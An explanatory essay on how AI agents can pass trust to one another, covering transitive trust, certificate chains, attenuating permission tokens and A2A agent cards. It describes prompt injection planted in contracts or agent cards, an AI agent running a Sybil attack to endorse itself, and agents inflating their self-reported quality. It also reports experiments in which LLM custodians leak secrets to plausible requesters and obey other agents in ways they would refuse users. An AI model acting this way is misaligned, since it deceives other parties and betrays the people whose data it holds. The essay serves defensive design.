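# Passing trust between AI agents: capability attestation, graded reputation and the conditions for transitive trust

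## What it means to trust an agent on another agent's word

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for a user and choose many of the steps themselves. Most run on a large language model. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a paper on authorisation, says agents differ from ordinary software because they run tools, and find and deal with other agents during a task. In its example, an agent that has written tests for a new software feature hands the job of submitting the code to a second agent that specialises in it. Nobody may have listed the agents it meets in advance, so an agent often has to decide whether to give work to a program it has never used. It decides on whatever evidence it can get, such as signed statements, records of earlier jobs, scores, or the word of an agent it already knows.

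A planning agent, A, works for a company's purchasing department and needs the clauses of a long supply contract summarised. A has worked with another agent, B, which did good work. B does not take this job but reports that a third agent, C, does such summaries well. A has never dealt with C. A is the relying agent, which must decide whether to trust C with the job. B is the intermediary, whose word A uses in deciding, and C is the target agent.

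A has other ways to get the summary. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists four options: an agent can do the task itself, give it to a sub-agent whose abilities it fully knows, give it to an agent it already trusts, or give it to one it has never worked with. The last option requires less trust when A can easily check the result. According to the paper, a mathematical proof or formally verified code needs hardly any trust because the delegator can test it, while open-ended research needs either a trusted worker or expensive oversight. A contract summary is closer to open-ended research, because A would have to read the contract to find out whether C has left out a clause, and that is the work it wanted to delegate.

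### How the job reaches C

A wire protocol specifies which fields the messages between programs have, what those fields mean and how the messages travel. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), one of two such protocols that matter here, connects an AI application to tools and data. In a sample message that the project published with its July specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), a client asks a server to run a tool named "search" on the word "otters". The message also carries a version number and the client's name, "my-app", which the client itself enters in a field that the protocol defines.

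The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets independent agents pass work to one another. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June, according to an article from the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts it. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* recommends MCP for tools and A2A for agents because a tool, such as a calculator, usually has fixed inputs and outputs. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant whose manager agent reads its stock records through MCP and asks suppliers' agents for ingredients through A2A. A supplier's agent may ask a question in return or offer a substitute for something out of stock.

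In the contract case, A would send C the document as an A2A task, and C might then consult a legal database through MCP. A would not see that second exchange. As Jones and Blount describe it, the remote agent runs its own side of the work, possibly with private information and several internal tools, while the client only tracks the task and receives the result. This makes it easy for companies to connect their agents without giving each other access to their systems, but A cannot watch C work and has to judge it by other evidence.

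### Identity, permission, ability and behaviour

A might want to know who C is, what C is allowed to do, what C is able to do, and how C has behaved. Evidence about one of these is often mistaken for evidence about another.

Names and certificates help establish who C is. The draft specification behind the Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* ties an agent's name to an internet domain, a certificate and an entry in a public log, so that A can check that C holds the right key. Even then, "identity" is ambiguous. Flanagan's *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), written after a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, distinguishes the identity of a piece of software from the identity of one running copy of it, and raises the case of an agent that creates a sub-agent for part of the job. If C does this, A may receive work from a program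 whose name it hasn't checked.

Flanagan writes that knowing which software is making a request reveals "remarkably little" about whether a service should allow it. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, makes the same complaint about the identity layer that engineers are now building for agents on the web. That layer will identify the agent but leave open whether to grant its request. A record of delegation does bear on permission. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes identity binding, which establishes on whose behalf an agent acts, from delegation, which limits the authority it receives. The services that the agent calls must then enforce those limits. A service can also confirm that an agent has authority for an action without learning which person granted it.

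Permission and ability are also separate. C may be permitted to open the contract but summarise it badly, and the reverse is also possible. According to *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), multi-agent systems increasingly need to represent, among other things, the difference between what an agent technically can do and what it may do for a particular requester. Writers on agents and on computer security use "capability" for both, so "ability" and "permission" are clearer terms.

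The easiest evidence of ability to produce is a capability claim, which is a statement that an agent has some ability. For example, C's published profile might include the line "summarises contracts". C's operator may sign the claim. The signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether C can summarise a contract. An attestation is a signed statement, by some party or device, about an agent's identity, software, ability or past work. If a testing firm attests to C's ability, A has better evidence than C's own claim, provided the firm ran a relevant test.

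To judge C's behaviour, A can look at ratings from earlier clients or at an execution record, which is a tamper-evident log of what C did on a task. Past work is also evidence of ability, and often the best available, but it only shows what C was like at the time. Hu and Rong (2025) note in *Inter-Agent Trust Models* that an agent with a good reputation can still be manipulated during use, for example through prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in the text that a language model reads. A contract could contain such instructions, since the other side may have written it.

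### Trust at second hand

For a program, trusting another program means estimating how likely it is to do a job and then acting on the estimate. *Trust and Reputation Systems*, a 2007 tutorial chapter by Jøsang, separates the two. Reliability trust is the estimate, which Jøsang, following the sociologist Diego Gambetta, defines as the subjective probability with which one party expects another to perform an action on which the first party's welfare depends. Decision trust is the willingness to depend on the other party in a given situation. Somebody who would refuse to climb down a worn rope in a fire drill might well use it in a real fire. They judge the rope equally reliable both times, but the alternatives differ. Similarly, A might put the chance that C's summary is accurate at 95 per cent, and accept that for an internal note but not for a contract that the company is about to sign.

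Trust also has a direction and a scope. A can trust B without B trusting A, and A's trust in B covers only some kinds of work. Both properties matter when A infers that it may trust C because A trusts B and B trusts C. This is a transitive trust inference, and it also requires a recommendation, in which B tells A about C.

Jøsang gives the standard counterexample to the idea that trust is transitive. Alice trusts Bob as a childminder, and Bob trusts Eric as a car mechanic. It does not follow that Alice can trust Eric with the child or with her car. Jøsang therefore calls trust "only conditionally transitive". The computer scientist Bruce Christianson had argued in the 1990s that trust does not pass along a chain automatically.

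Jøsang attributes the failure to scope, since Alice trusts Bob with children and Bob trusts Eric with cars. This explains why Alice can't rely on Bob's trust in Eric when choosing a childminder. Why she can't rely on it when choosing a mechanic needs a little more explanation, because Bob's trust in Eric does concern cars. Alice has no reason to think that Bob can tell a good mechanic from a bad one, since his reliability with children isn't evidence that he can.

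So the inference needs two sorts of trust. Functional trust is trust that an agent will do a stated task well. Referral trust is trust that an agent judges other agents well and reports its judgement honestly. If Bob has shown Alice several times that he knows about car maintenance, she can have referral trust in him on that subject, and when he recommends Eric, whose repairs he has seen for himself, she has grounds for functional trust in Eric. These grounds are indirect, since she has never seen Eric repair anything. (Jøsang's formal requirements for longer chains extend this pattern, with referral trust at every link except the last.)

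A has less reason to rely on B's message about C than it first appeared, because A's good experience was with B's own work. That experience supports functional trust in B, but relying on the message requires referral trust. If B's earlier jobs included contract summaries, B can probably recognise a good one. But B's competence doesn't show that it is honest, and B may have something to gain from recommending C, for example if the same company runs both agents or C's operator pays for referrals. Earlier recommendations by B that turned out well would be better evidence.

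The source of B's opinion also matters. Jøsang wants recommendations to rest on first-hand experience, to avoid dependence and loops. If B only repeats what a fourth agent told it, and that agent also reports to A, then A hears two recommendations based on only one agent's experience.

### Reputation and false crowds

If A knows nobody who has used C, it can consult C's reputation, which is what a community in general thinks of C. Unlike trust, reputation is public. As Jøsang observes, a person can trust a friend despite the friend's bad reputation, because private experience usually outweighs what others report. A graded reputation is a numerical score based on ratings or outcomes, such as 4.7 out of 5 over 200 jobs, rather than a simple approval or rejection. The score lets A compare C with other candidates, but it can hide what kind of work was rated, since 200 well-rated translations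 would produce the same score as 200 equally well-rated contract summaries.

According to Hu and Rong, reputation works when raters give honest feedback, identities last long enough for a history to matter, and agents care about future business. Easily created identities undermine all three conditions. In a Sybil attack, one controller creates many identities to gain influence that a single identity would not have. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an AI agent that registers many more identities and uses them to endorse itself to improve its reputation. Another agent, vetting it before a deal, looks up its score and goes ahead. Any warning from a real former client is lost among the false endorsements. The reputation system counts endorsing identities as a sign of trust but cannot trace them to a single source.

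*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* treats binding every agent to a human principal as the fundamental remedy for false crowds of agents, since others can then see when several belong to the same principal. But linking agents to people may also compromise those people's privacy. Flanagan worries about identifiers that would let different services connect a person's activities, because an agent's requests can reveal what its user wants, under what constraints, and what the user is prepared to delegate.

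### Six bases for trust between agents

Hu and Rong sort the mechanisms in current agent protocols into six types.

| Basis | What A relies on | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | Verifiable credentials, typically from a third party | The issuer may be careless or compromised; a credential can outlast good behaviour |
| Claim | C's description of itself | Nobody has checked it |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of what C ran or did | Costly; a harmful procedure can run correctly |
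| Stake | Collateral that C forfeits for misbehaviour | Somebody must detect the fault; cheating may pay more than the stake |
| Reputation | Ratings and history | Collusion, Sybil attacks, no record for newcomers |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what C can do | Limits useful work too; C may escape them |

Their comparison relies on argument, without experiments. They conclude that no single basis is enough. They would require proof and stake before any high-impact action, use briefs to establish identity, and use reputation to help choose among candidates. Constraint differs from the other bases because it reduces what A stands to lose but gives A no information about C. If A sends only the clauses in question, with the names and prices removed, a bad recommendation from B does less harm.

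A still has to decide what to conclude from B's message. Suppose it reads, in full, "C summarises contracts well". A learns directly only that B sent it. For C to be likely to summarise A's contract well, B must have seen C's work, been able to judge it and reported its judgement honestly. The contracts that C handled for B must also have resembled A's, and the program now called C must be the one that B used. A certificate, an execution record or a score would depend on different conditions, but A can still ask what each one tells it about C and what must be true for that to follow.

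## Certificate chains: passing on identity and permission

B's recommendation of C is worthless to A if the agent calling itself C is not the one B worked with. Anybody on an open network can run a program and call it C, so agents identify themselves with pairs of cryptographic keys. C signs its messages with a private key that it keeps secret, and anybody who has the matching public key can check the signatures. A then needs to know that the public key it has for C is really C's. A certificate is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certification authority, that a certain public key belongs to a certain name. If A doesn't have that authority's public key, it needs a certificate for that key signed by another authority, and so on until it reaches an authority whose key it already has. These certificates form a chain.

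### Checking a chain

*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, 2008) sets out the internet's standard procedure for checking a certificate chain. A begins with a trust anchor, which is the name and public key of an authority it has decided to accept. The procedure cannot establish that this key is genuine, so A must have got it in some other trustworthy way, for example along with its software. Suppose the anchor belongs to a root authority, which has certified a regional authority, which has in turn certified C. A checks the regional authority's certificate first, then C's.

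1. A checks the signature on the regional authority's certificate with the root's public key, and checks that the certificate gives the root as its issuer.
2. It checks that the certificate is in date and that the root has not revoked it.
3. It checks the name in the certificate against any limits on names that apply at this point in the chain. The root can, for instance, let the regional authority certify only names under one company's domain.
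4. It checks that the regional authority may issue certificates in turn, and takes that authority's name and public key from the certificate.
5. It repeats steps 1 to 3 on C's certificate, now with the regional authority's name and key in place of the root's.

If any check fails, A rejects the chain. Otherwise, A accepts that the public key in the last certificate belongs to the party it names. Anybody can copy a certificate, so A also asks C to sign something new, which only the holder of the matching private key can do.

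Cooper describes the main goal of the procedure as verifying the binding between a name and a public key, and A may conclude no more than that. The procedure doesn't assess C's work, and neither does revocation. An authority that revokes a certificate can give one of ten reason codes, such as a compromised key, a changed affiliation or the end of the holder's operations, but none is for poor work. Revocation can also come late, so A may already have accepted an impostor's signature. The authority may add the date from which it suspects that somebody else had the key, which can be earlier than the date of revocation.

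The standard leaves the choice of trust anchors to the relying party, but software makers usually choose for their users. Common applications come with more than a hundred root certificates, and a valid chain can begin at any of them.

Agent Name Service applies this kind of identity check to agents. In its sample record, a payment agent's name combines a version number with the operator's domain. A peer can check the domain, the key and whether the registration is current. The version number could be useful to A, since B's good experience may have been with an earlier version of C. But the operator assigns the number, and if the operator replaced the language model inside C without changing the number, the checks would still succeed. The project also says that "Applications still decide what a peer may do."

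### Introducers instead of authorities

PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), an encryption program by Phil Zimmermann, uses a web of trust instead of certification authorities. Zimmermann described this approach in the manual for version 2.0 in 1992. Any user can sign a statement that a key belongs to a certain person, ideally after meeting that person and checking an identity document. Each user also chooses introducers, whose signatures on other people's keys they are willing to accept. Typically, the program accepts a key signed by one fully trusted introducer or three partly trusted ones, but users can change these numbers.

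Suppose A has marked B as a fully trusted introducer and B has signed C's key. A's program now accepts the key as C's, but it does not accept C as an introducer. If C signs a fourth agent's key, the program ignores that signature until A also marks C as a trusted introducer.

This control takes a lot of work. A newcomer has to find people to sign their key, and whoever receives the key must accept those people as introducers. In 2022, the largest group of PGP keys that were all connected to one another by paths of signatures had about 60,000 members. But a path is useful only to someone who has reason to think that everyone along it signs honestly and carefully. Software agents would have more difficulty because they can't meet and show a passport. One operator might also run all three partly trusted introducers, and the threshold of three would then offer no protection.

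A PGP signature, like an authority's certificate, is a statement about a key. Someone who signs a key after checking the owner's passport may not know whether the owner does good work.

### Why B's trust should not become A's automatically

In both systems, A accepts statements by parties it has never examined. *Why isn't trust transitive?* (Christianson and Harbison, 1997) objects to accounts of trust in which B can add to A's trust assumptions without A's explicit consent, and sometimes without A's knowledge. *Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013) develops the argument.

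He accepts that if A trusts B and B trusts C, A can trust C. But he argues against making transitivity a rule of inference, so that whenever A trusts B and B trusts C, it follows that A trusts C. Suppose A trusts B but has concluded that another agent, Rob, is an attacker. If B then decides to trust Rob, the rule implies that A trusts Rob too, even though A still believes that Rob is an attacker. If B keeps its trust decisions private, as a company might with its list of suppliers, A may not find out until Rob has done damage.

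For Christianson, trust in the design of secure systems stands in for knowledge that an agent can't get, so it always involves risk. He borrows an example from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, in which a visitor may feel safe in a room with a psychopath who is shackled to the wall, but doesn't trust the psychopath. On this view, a system is better if it demands less trust from its users, and they should be able to tell which risks they are taking. Christianson calls this trust confinement. If B can add to the list of agents that A trusts, A can't confine its trust.

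His main example is a tree of certification authorities. Suppose a root authority has two authorities below it, North and South. A is a client of North, and C is a client of South. A wants C's public key.

- A trusts North to supply the right key for C, but North doesn't know it.
- North trusts the root to supply it, but the root doesn't know it either.
- South knows the key, because C is its client. So A has to assume that the root trusts South.

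Trust now runs up the tree from North to the root, then down to South. A client on the other side needs the same links in reverse. The clients therefore have to assume that trust is transitive and that it is symmetric between authorities, so every authority trusts every other and every client trusts the whole tree. A never chose South, but cannot tell if South confuses C's key with another client's or lies about it. Christianson considers the arrangement "hopelessly risky" at this point, and thinks that passing keys along a web of trust causes similar problems.

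The standard path check solves part of this problem. A holds the root's key itself, so it doesn't need North's assessment of the root, and limits on names can prevent South from certifying agents that belong to North. But A still depends on South, which it did not choose, for every name that South may certify.

### Reliance and trust

Things will go wrong for A if South makes a mistake, but Christianson would call this reliance rather than trust. Reliance is transitive: if A relies on B to do something, and B relies on C, then A relies on C even if it has never heard of C. But A can rely on an agent without trusting it. In Christianson's example, Alice needs a security certificate for her software. Only Bob may issue it, and he relies on Carol to run the tests. Alice relies on them both, but she doesn't have to trust them, because the tests are public and she can run them herself to find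 out whether Bob acted correctly.

Agent A can sometimes use the work of a long chain of strangers without forming an opinion of any of them, if the result is easy to check. A contract summary is not easy to check, so relying on one means trusting the agents who produced it.

Christianson also distinguishes trust from the belief that someone is trustworthy. Alice may trust Bob because she has no alternative, or because an insurer will pay if he lets her down. In the terms used earlier, this is decision trust without much reliability trust.

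### Trust depends on how the agent sees the world

The rule of inference treats "trusts" as a plain relation between two parties, like "is taller than". Christianson argues that it is more like "believes", because whether A trusts C depends on how A understands the world as well as how the world is. Somebody may trust Heosphoros (the Greek name for the morning star) and distrust Hesperos (the evening star) without realising that both are the planet Venus. Likewise, A may refuse to deal with an agent under one name and employ it under another. He concludes that trusting strangers until they misbehave is unsafe, since an agent that has misbehaved can come back under a new name.

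To show how this blocks transitivity, he defines trust as a rule that an agent applies to what it hears. A trusts B about some statement X if the following holds: when A believes that B says X, A believes X. He then tries to prove that trust is transitive, to see where the proof fails. Suppose A trusts B about X, B trusts C about X, A knows both of these things, and C tells A that X is true. A might reason like this:

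1. If B knew what C has said, B would believe X, because B trusts C.
2. A trusts B's competence on the subject, so A should believe whatever B would believe.
3. Therefore A should believe X.

The argument doesn't depend on B being honest, which suggests that something is wrong with it. The mistake is in the first step. A knows what C said to A, but C might not say the same to B, and B might not understand the words in the same way.

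Christianson gives a case in which they differ. C keeps a backup of B's secret key, and somebody threatens to shut C down for good while B is offline. B wants the key to stay available and secret, but C can no longer ensure both. C can either broadcast the key, which lets others have it, or destroy it, which leaves B without the backup. C sends A the message "Please tell him his key is", followed by a string of characters, to pass on to B. B and C have agreed in advance that this message means C has destroyed the key. A wrongly takes the string for the key. Yet B was right to trust C, and B hasn't lied to A, because B hasn't said anything.

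The example is contrived, but the same thing can happen in ordinary business. C might advertise "complete contract summaries" in its profile. B has used C for a year and knows that C leaves out the annexes, which B never needs. B's trust in C is well founded, but A would be misled by adopting it. Christianson gives another case in which nobody conceals anything. Bob recommends Carol's garage to Alice because Carol has always serviced his car well. Carol gives Bob special treatment because she would like to go out with him, and Alice gets worse service. An agent could similarly favour a large customer's jobs because its operator wants to keep that customer.

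A counterexample to a rule of inference shows only that the conclusion does not follow from the premises alone, so none of this shows that recommendations are usually wrong. Christianson rules out the inference that A should trust C merely because B does, but lets A add its own premises, for example that B would say the same thing to A as it says to C. If A decides to trust C, it should know that it has made that decision and which assumptions it rests on.

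### Permission that can only shrink

Permission behaves differently, partly because it works by jurisdiction, which Christianson distinguishes from trust. If Bob is in charge of allocating keys and tells Alice "your key is K", his saying so makes it true. Similarly, when the company that owns a contract says that A may read it, A may read it. A can pass on part of this permission, and the agent that receives it then has it, whereas no statement by A or B can make C good at summarising.

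Permission can therefore pass along a chain of agents that don't know each other, provided that none can pass on more than it has. Engineers encode permission in tokens, signed pieces of data that an agent presents with its request. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026), a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes a token that lists the tools an agent may use and the values it may give them. An agent that holds such a token can make one with the same or less authority for the next agent, without contacting the original issuer. At the end of the chain, an enforcement point (the component that allows or refuses the request) checks every token back to the root.

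Suppose B accepts the contract job and gives part of it to C, rather than recommending C. The chain of permission then has three links.

| Link | Allowed action | Documents | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company to A | Read and comment | All supply contracts | 18:00 |
| A to B | Read | Contract 114 | 15:00 |
| B to C | Read | Clauses 1 to 20 of contract 114 | 14:30 |

Let P₁ be the set of requests that the company allows A to make, K₂ the set that satisfies the conditions A added for B, and K₃ the set that satisfies the conditions B added for C. C may then make the requests in

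P₃ = P₁ ∩ K₂ ∩ K₃.

Each new condition can only remove requests from the set, so P₃ lies inside P₁ whatever A and B write. C can read clause 12 at 14:00, but it can't read clause 25, comment on clause 12, or read anything at 14:45. If B had carelessly given C "all supply contracts until midnight", C would still have access only to contract 114, and only until 15:00, because A's conditions continue to apply.

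Macaroons, a kind of token that came out of Google, do this with a keyed hash. This is a function, written HMAC, that turns a secret key and a text into a short code from which nobody can recover the key. The document store has a secret key k. The company's grant to A has an identifier, id, and the conditions that A and B add are the texts c₁ and c₂. The codes are

s₀ = HMAC(k, id), s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁), s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂).

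C receives id, c₁, c₂ and the last code, s₂. It can add a condition c₃ by calculating HMAC(s₂, c₃). It can't remove B's condition, because it would need s₁, which it can't calculate from s₂. When C makes a request, the document store recalculates the codes from k and tests whether the request meets every condition.

Only somebody who has k can check a macaroon. Biscuit, now an Eclipse Foundation project, uses public-key signatures, so any service with the issuer's public key can check the token. A Biscuit token consists of blocks, and its holder can add a block with further restrictions while offline. If somebody changes or removes a block, the signature no longer matches. The operator has to keep separate records to revoke a token before it expires. Unlike macaroons, Niyikiza's proposal requires the agent that presents a token to prove that it holds a matching private key, so a thief can't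 use a copied token on its own. It also compares each token with the one before it, so B's careless grant to C would make the chain invalid, whereas a macaroon would ignore the excess.

C's identity matters much less here than it did for a recommendation. B can still bring in C without telling A, but C can use the token only for what A allowed B to do. A can also forbid further delegation, since Niyikiza's tokens limit the length of the chain. A therefore keeps the control over its risks that Christianson thought the rule of transitivity would take away.

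The guarantee covers only what C can do with this token. C might have broad access to the company's files from some other job, and a cleverly worded request could get it to use that access on B's behalf. Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy. Niyikiza's remedy is for the agent to act under the token that came with the task instead of its own standing authority. The token also doesn't prevent C from copying clauses it was allowed to read.

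### Recording who acts for whom

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to accounts and services. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes an extension that lets a program present a token to an authorisation server and receive another to use elsewhere. The extension supports both impersonation and delegation. In impersonation, the service that receives the new token can't tell the program from the user it acts for. In delegation, the program keeps its own identity and the token names both. A field called the actor claim, "act", records who is acting, and one actor claim can contain another to show a chain of delegation.

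The actor claim could record that C acts for B, B for A, and A for an employee in purchasing. This record helps show afterwards who did what, but it doesn't limit C's authority, which the server decides when it issues the new token. The exchange also doesn't closely link the new token to the old one, so C's token may remain valid after the server revokes B's. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the earlier actors in a nested claim are there for information only, and that the standard doesn't define how to validate the path from one exchange to the next. They propose several ways to validate it. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* is one example of engineers' efforts to keep such context intact through a whole workflow.

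A central server can apply the current rules and refuse a grant immediately, but it has to be available at every step. Niyikiza considers this a handicap for agents that make many calls in quick succession or work across several companies. Engineers have not settled on a design. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, found many competing proposals for authorising agents, including two that were developed independently but had the same name, AAuth.

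The proposals tend to separate identity from permission. In their draft *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications*, which expired in September 2026, King, Ramdhany and Liu (2026) state that two agents do not trust each other just because they are under the same administration. Each interaction needs its own policy decision, which a gateway between the organisations enforces. Their example rule names the agent, the user it acts for and the resource it may use.

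### When a language model decides

Language models are bad at separating identity from permission when they have to make the decision themselves. In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) ran conversations between two agents, a custodian with sensitive information and a seeker that wanted help with a task. In one case, a project manager asks for the cost of a team to plan a budget. The total payroll is enough, so the custodian discloses too much if it adds names and individual salaries. In another, a gold company's warehouse is on fire and an employee asks the manager for the door code, which the manager has orders not to share with anyone.

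The researchers wrote 19 such scenarios, set in companies, on a deep-sea expedition and in a colony on Mars. They gave the custodian a level of trust in the seeker of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. In the prompts this could take the form of telling the manager that it didn't trust the employee at all, or that it trusted him very much. They tested four models and three software frameworks for running agents, and collected 1,488 conversations. For each they recorded whether the custodian's final answer contained more than the task needed. These are the average rates of excessive disclosure in the framework that they used for all four models:

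| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

In the other two frameworks, tested only with DeepSeek, the rate was higher at low trust and rose less, from 38 to 56 per cent in one and from 26 to 47 per cent in the other.

Telling the manager that it trusts an employee does not change the order to keep the code secret. If the model then gives the code away more readily, it is treating a fact about the other agent as permission. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than the table suggests, because Xu and colleagues also made the trust level control how strictly the custodian refused and how much detail it gave. Part of the increase may therefore come from the set-up rather than the model's reaction to trust. They varied how much the custodian trusted the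 seeker but never gave the seeker a verified identity, so the figures do not measure the effect of a valid certificate. The models tested are also well behind those of late 2026, which may disclose less.

Openly malicious requests, including impersonation, led to excessive disclosure in 20 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for requests that were urgent or outside the agreed task. A model may be fairly good at detecting obvious impostors and still disclose too much to a fellow agent that claims a plausible emergency. Other researchers have found that some models carry out harmful requests from another agent that they would refuse if a user made them directly.

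Xu and colleagues tried two defences. One split the sensitive information among several custodians, so that no single agent could reveal all of it. The other added a guardian agent, which coached the custodian and checked its answers. At the highest trust level, splitting reduced the share of conversations that ended in excessive disclosure from 71 to 38 per cent for Llama-3-8B and from 50 to 39 per cent for DeepSeek. The guardian did about as well. These rates are still far too high for a system that protects salaries or door codes.

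Permission therefore has to be checked outside the model, by ordinary software that compares the request with a token and ignores how trustworthy the other agent seems. In the contract example, the document store refuses C's request for clause 25 even if C has persuaded A and B that it needs the clause. Like the shackles in Nissenbaum's example, the check reduces how much trust anyone needs. The check has to happen before the model receives the information, because no token can stop a model from repeating what it has already read. A custodian with the full salary list in its prompt can always be talked into revealing some of it. If it has only a tool that returns the total payroll, it has no individual salaries to reveal, however much it trusts the project manager.

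## Agent cards: advertised abilities in A2A and MCP

A token can establish that C may read the contract, but A also has to decide whether C can summarise it. In A2A, A's first evidence is usually C's agent card, a file in which C's operator describes C to other agents. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires every agent that accepts A2A tasks to have one. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), the project froze version 1.0 in March 2026. By November the stable release was 1.0.1, and *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 1.1 was nearly ready.

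### What a card contains

An operator normally publishes the card at a fixed path on its own website, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`, so A can find it if it knows the domain. A can also get cards from a catalogue, or its own operator can supply them in advance. These are the fields, with examples of what C's card might contain:

| Field | Required | Example for C |
|---|---|---|
| `name`, `description` | Yes | "Clause Reader", "Summarises commercial contracts" |
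| `version` | Yes | 2.3.0, a number the operator chooses |
| `supportedInterfaces` | Yes | The addresses where C accepts messages, in order of preference |
| `capabilities` | Yes | Whether C can send partial results as it works |
| `defaultInputModes`, `defaultOutputModes` | Yes | PDF in, plain text out |
| `skills` | Yes | The kinds of task C offers |
| `provider` | No | The operator's name and website |
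| `securitySchemes`, `securityRequirements` | No | How a client must log in |
| `documentationUrl`, `iconUrl` | No | Links to a manual and a logo |
| `signatures` | No | One or more digital signatures on the card |

The `capabilities` field covers only features of the protocol. A can easily check an entry there, for example by seeing whether partial results arrive. C's abilities appear under `skills`. Each skill has an identifier, a name, a description and some keywords, and the operator can add sample requests and accepted file formats. In the specification's sample card, a route-planning agent offers a "Traffic-Aware Route Optimizer" with keywords such as "maps" and "traffic". One of its sample requests is for a route to San Francisco airport that avoids tolls.

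The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes skills as behaviours that the agent "is likely to succeed at", but no field gives the likelihood. The words used to describe skills have no fixed meaning either. As Ghumare points out, to match a job to a skill, a client must use its own routing table or ask a language model to read the card. Ghumare also compares the card's sample requests to product copy, because they help the agent win work.

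### What a signature on the card shows

C's operator can sign the card with a private key, as described for certificates. Two programs may write the same card with its fields in a different order, which would change the signature, so the operator first puts the card into a standard form. It drops the `signatures` field and certain fields that hold only default values, sorts the rest and removes unnecessary spaces. It then writes a short header with the signing method and key name, signs the header and card together, and adds the result to the card.

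To check the signature, A does the following:

1. It takes the signature out of the card.
2. It gets the public key that the header names, either from its own store of trusted keys or from an address in the header.
3. It puts the rest of the card into the same standard form.
4. It tests the signature against that text with the public key.

If the test succeeds, nobody has altered the card since the holder of the key signed it. The test therefore catches anyone who copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address where clients send their work. But the second step is weak because whoever signs the card also writes the header, so an impostor can sign a false card with its own key and give that key's address. A therefore has to confirm independently that the key belongs to C's operator, for example by checking that the address is on the operator's own domain.

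Even with the right key, the signature shows only who made the claim, not whether it is true. A signed description can also contain a prompt injection aimed at the language model that reads the card. Ghumare advises developers to treat the card as untrusted input and to decide separately whether to give work to the organisation behind the key. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that the assurance from signing is limited to agents that choose to sign, so many cards may lack it.

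### Tool descriptions in MCP

An MCP server describes each of its tools with a name, a description and a schema specifying the data the tool takes and returns. A tool for searching contracts might take a contract number and a keyword, and return a list of clauses. The schema is more exact than an A2A skill, so A's software can check a request's form before sending it. A skill such as "summarises contracts" leaves more for the two agents to work out in conversation.

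*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) finds that both formats describe how to call a tool or agent but have no standard place to state how often it gives a correct result, which inputs it handles badly, what evidence supports the claim or when to check it again. A correct schema doesn't help much with this, because the search tool can return a well-formed list of clauses and still miss the one that matters.

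### How many cards follow the specification

Some published cards are malformed. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a catalogue page on APIs.io, lists 421 providers that serve a card. Of these, 258 (61 per cent) pass all its structural checks. Another 124 fail a serious check, for example by giving `capabilities` as a list instead of an object with named entries, and 36 still use an old path that current clients don't check.

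The 61 per cent is only a rough measure of conformity with version 1.0. The catalogue treats `supportedInterfaces` as an error and expects `additionalInterfaces`, but version 1.0 requires `supportedInterfaces`. Some of the cards it fails may be correct, and many that it passes declare the older version 0.3. An earlier count by API Evangelist, from the same group, found 65 cards, of which a conforming client could read ten. API Evangelist attributes this to a lack of feedback, since a company that puts a faulty file on its website isn't told about the error.

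Public cards are also rare. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) describes a search of 36.1 million internet domains that found 310 cards. Companies may have many more on private networks, where they already know the other agents.

### Choosing an agent by its own claims

Suppose that A finds ten cards offering contract summaries, and that each also gives a quality score written by the agent's operator. A could simply choose the highest score. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated this with ten agents whose true quality ranged from 0.45 to 0.95. Seven reported their quality almost exactly. The other three exaggerated by 0.35 to 0.45, which put their scores above everyone else's. Prakash then assigned 100 tasks by each of three methods:

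| How the router chose | Average quality of the work |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.68 |
| By the highest self-reported score | 0.55 |
| By the highest true quality | 0.95 |

Choosing by self-reported score did worse than ignoring the scores, because the router gave every task to an agent that exaggerated. This follows from the set-up, in which the worst exaggerators were also poor agents. In the third method, which Prakash calls "attested" routing, the router had the true values, and no third party attested to anything. Its result of 0.95 is therefore what perfect information would achieve, and a real evaluation scheme would do less well.

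Prakash also varied the number of agents, the share that exaggerated and the size of the exaggeration. Choosing agents by their self-reported scores did worse than choosing at random in 10 of 36 combinations, mostly where at least 30 per cent of agents exaggerated by a medium or large amount. When few agents exaggerated, or the exaggeration was small, the scores could still be better than random choice.

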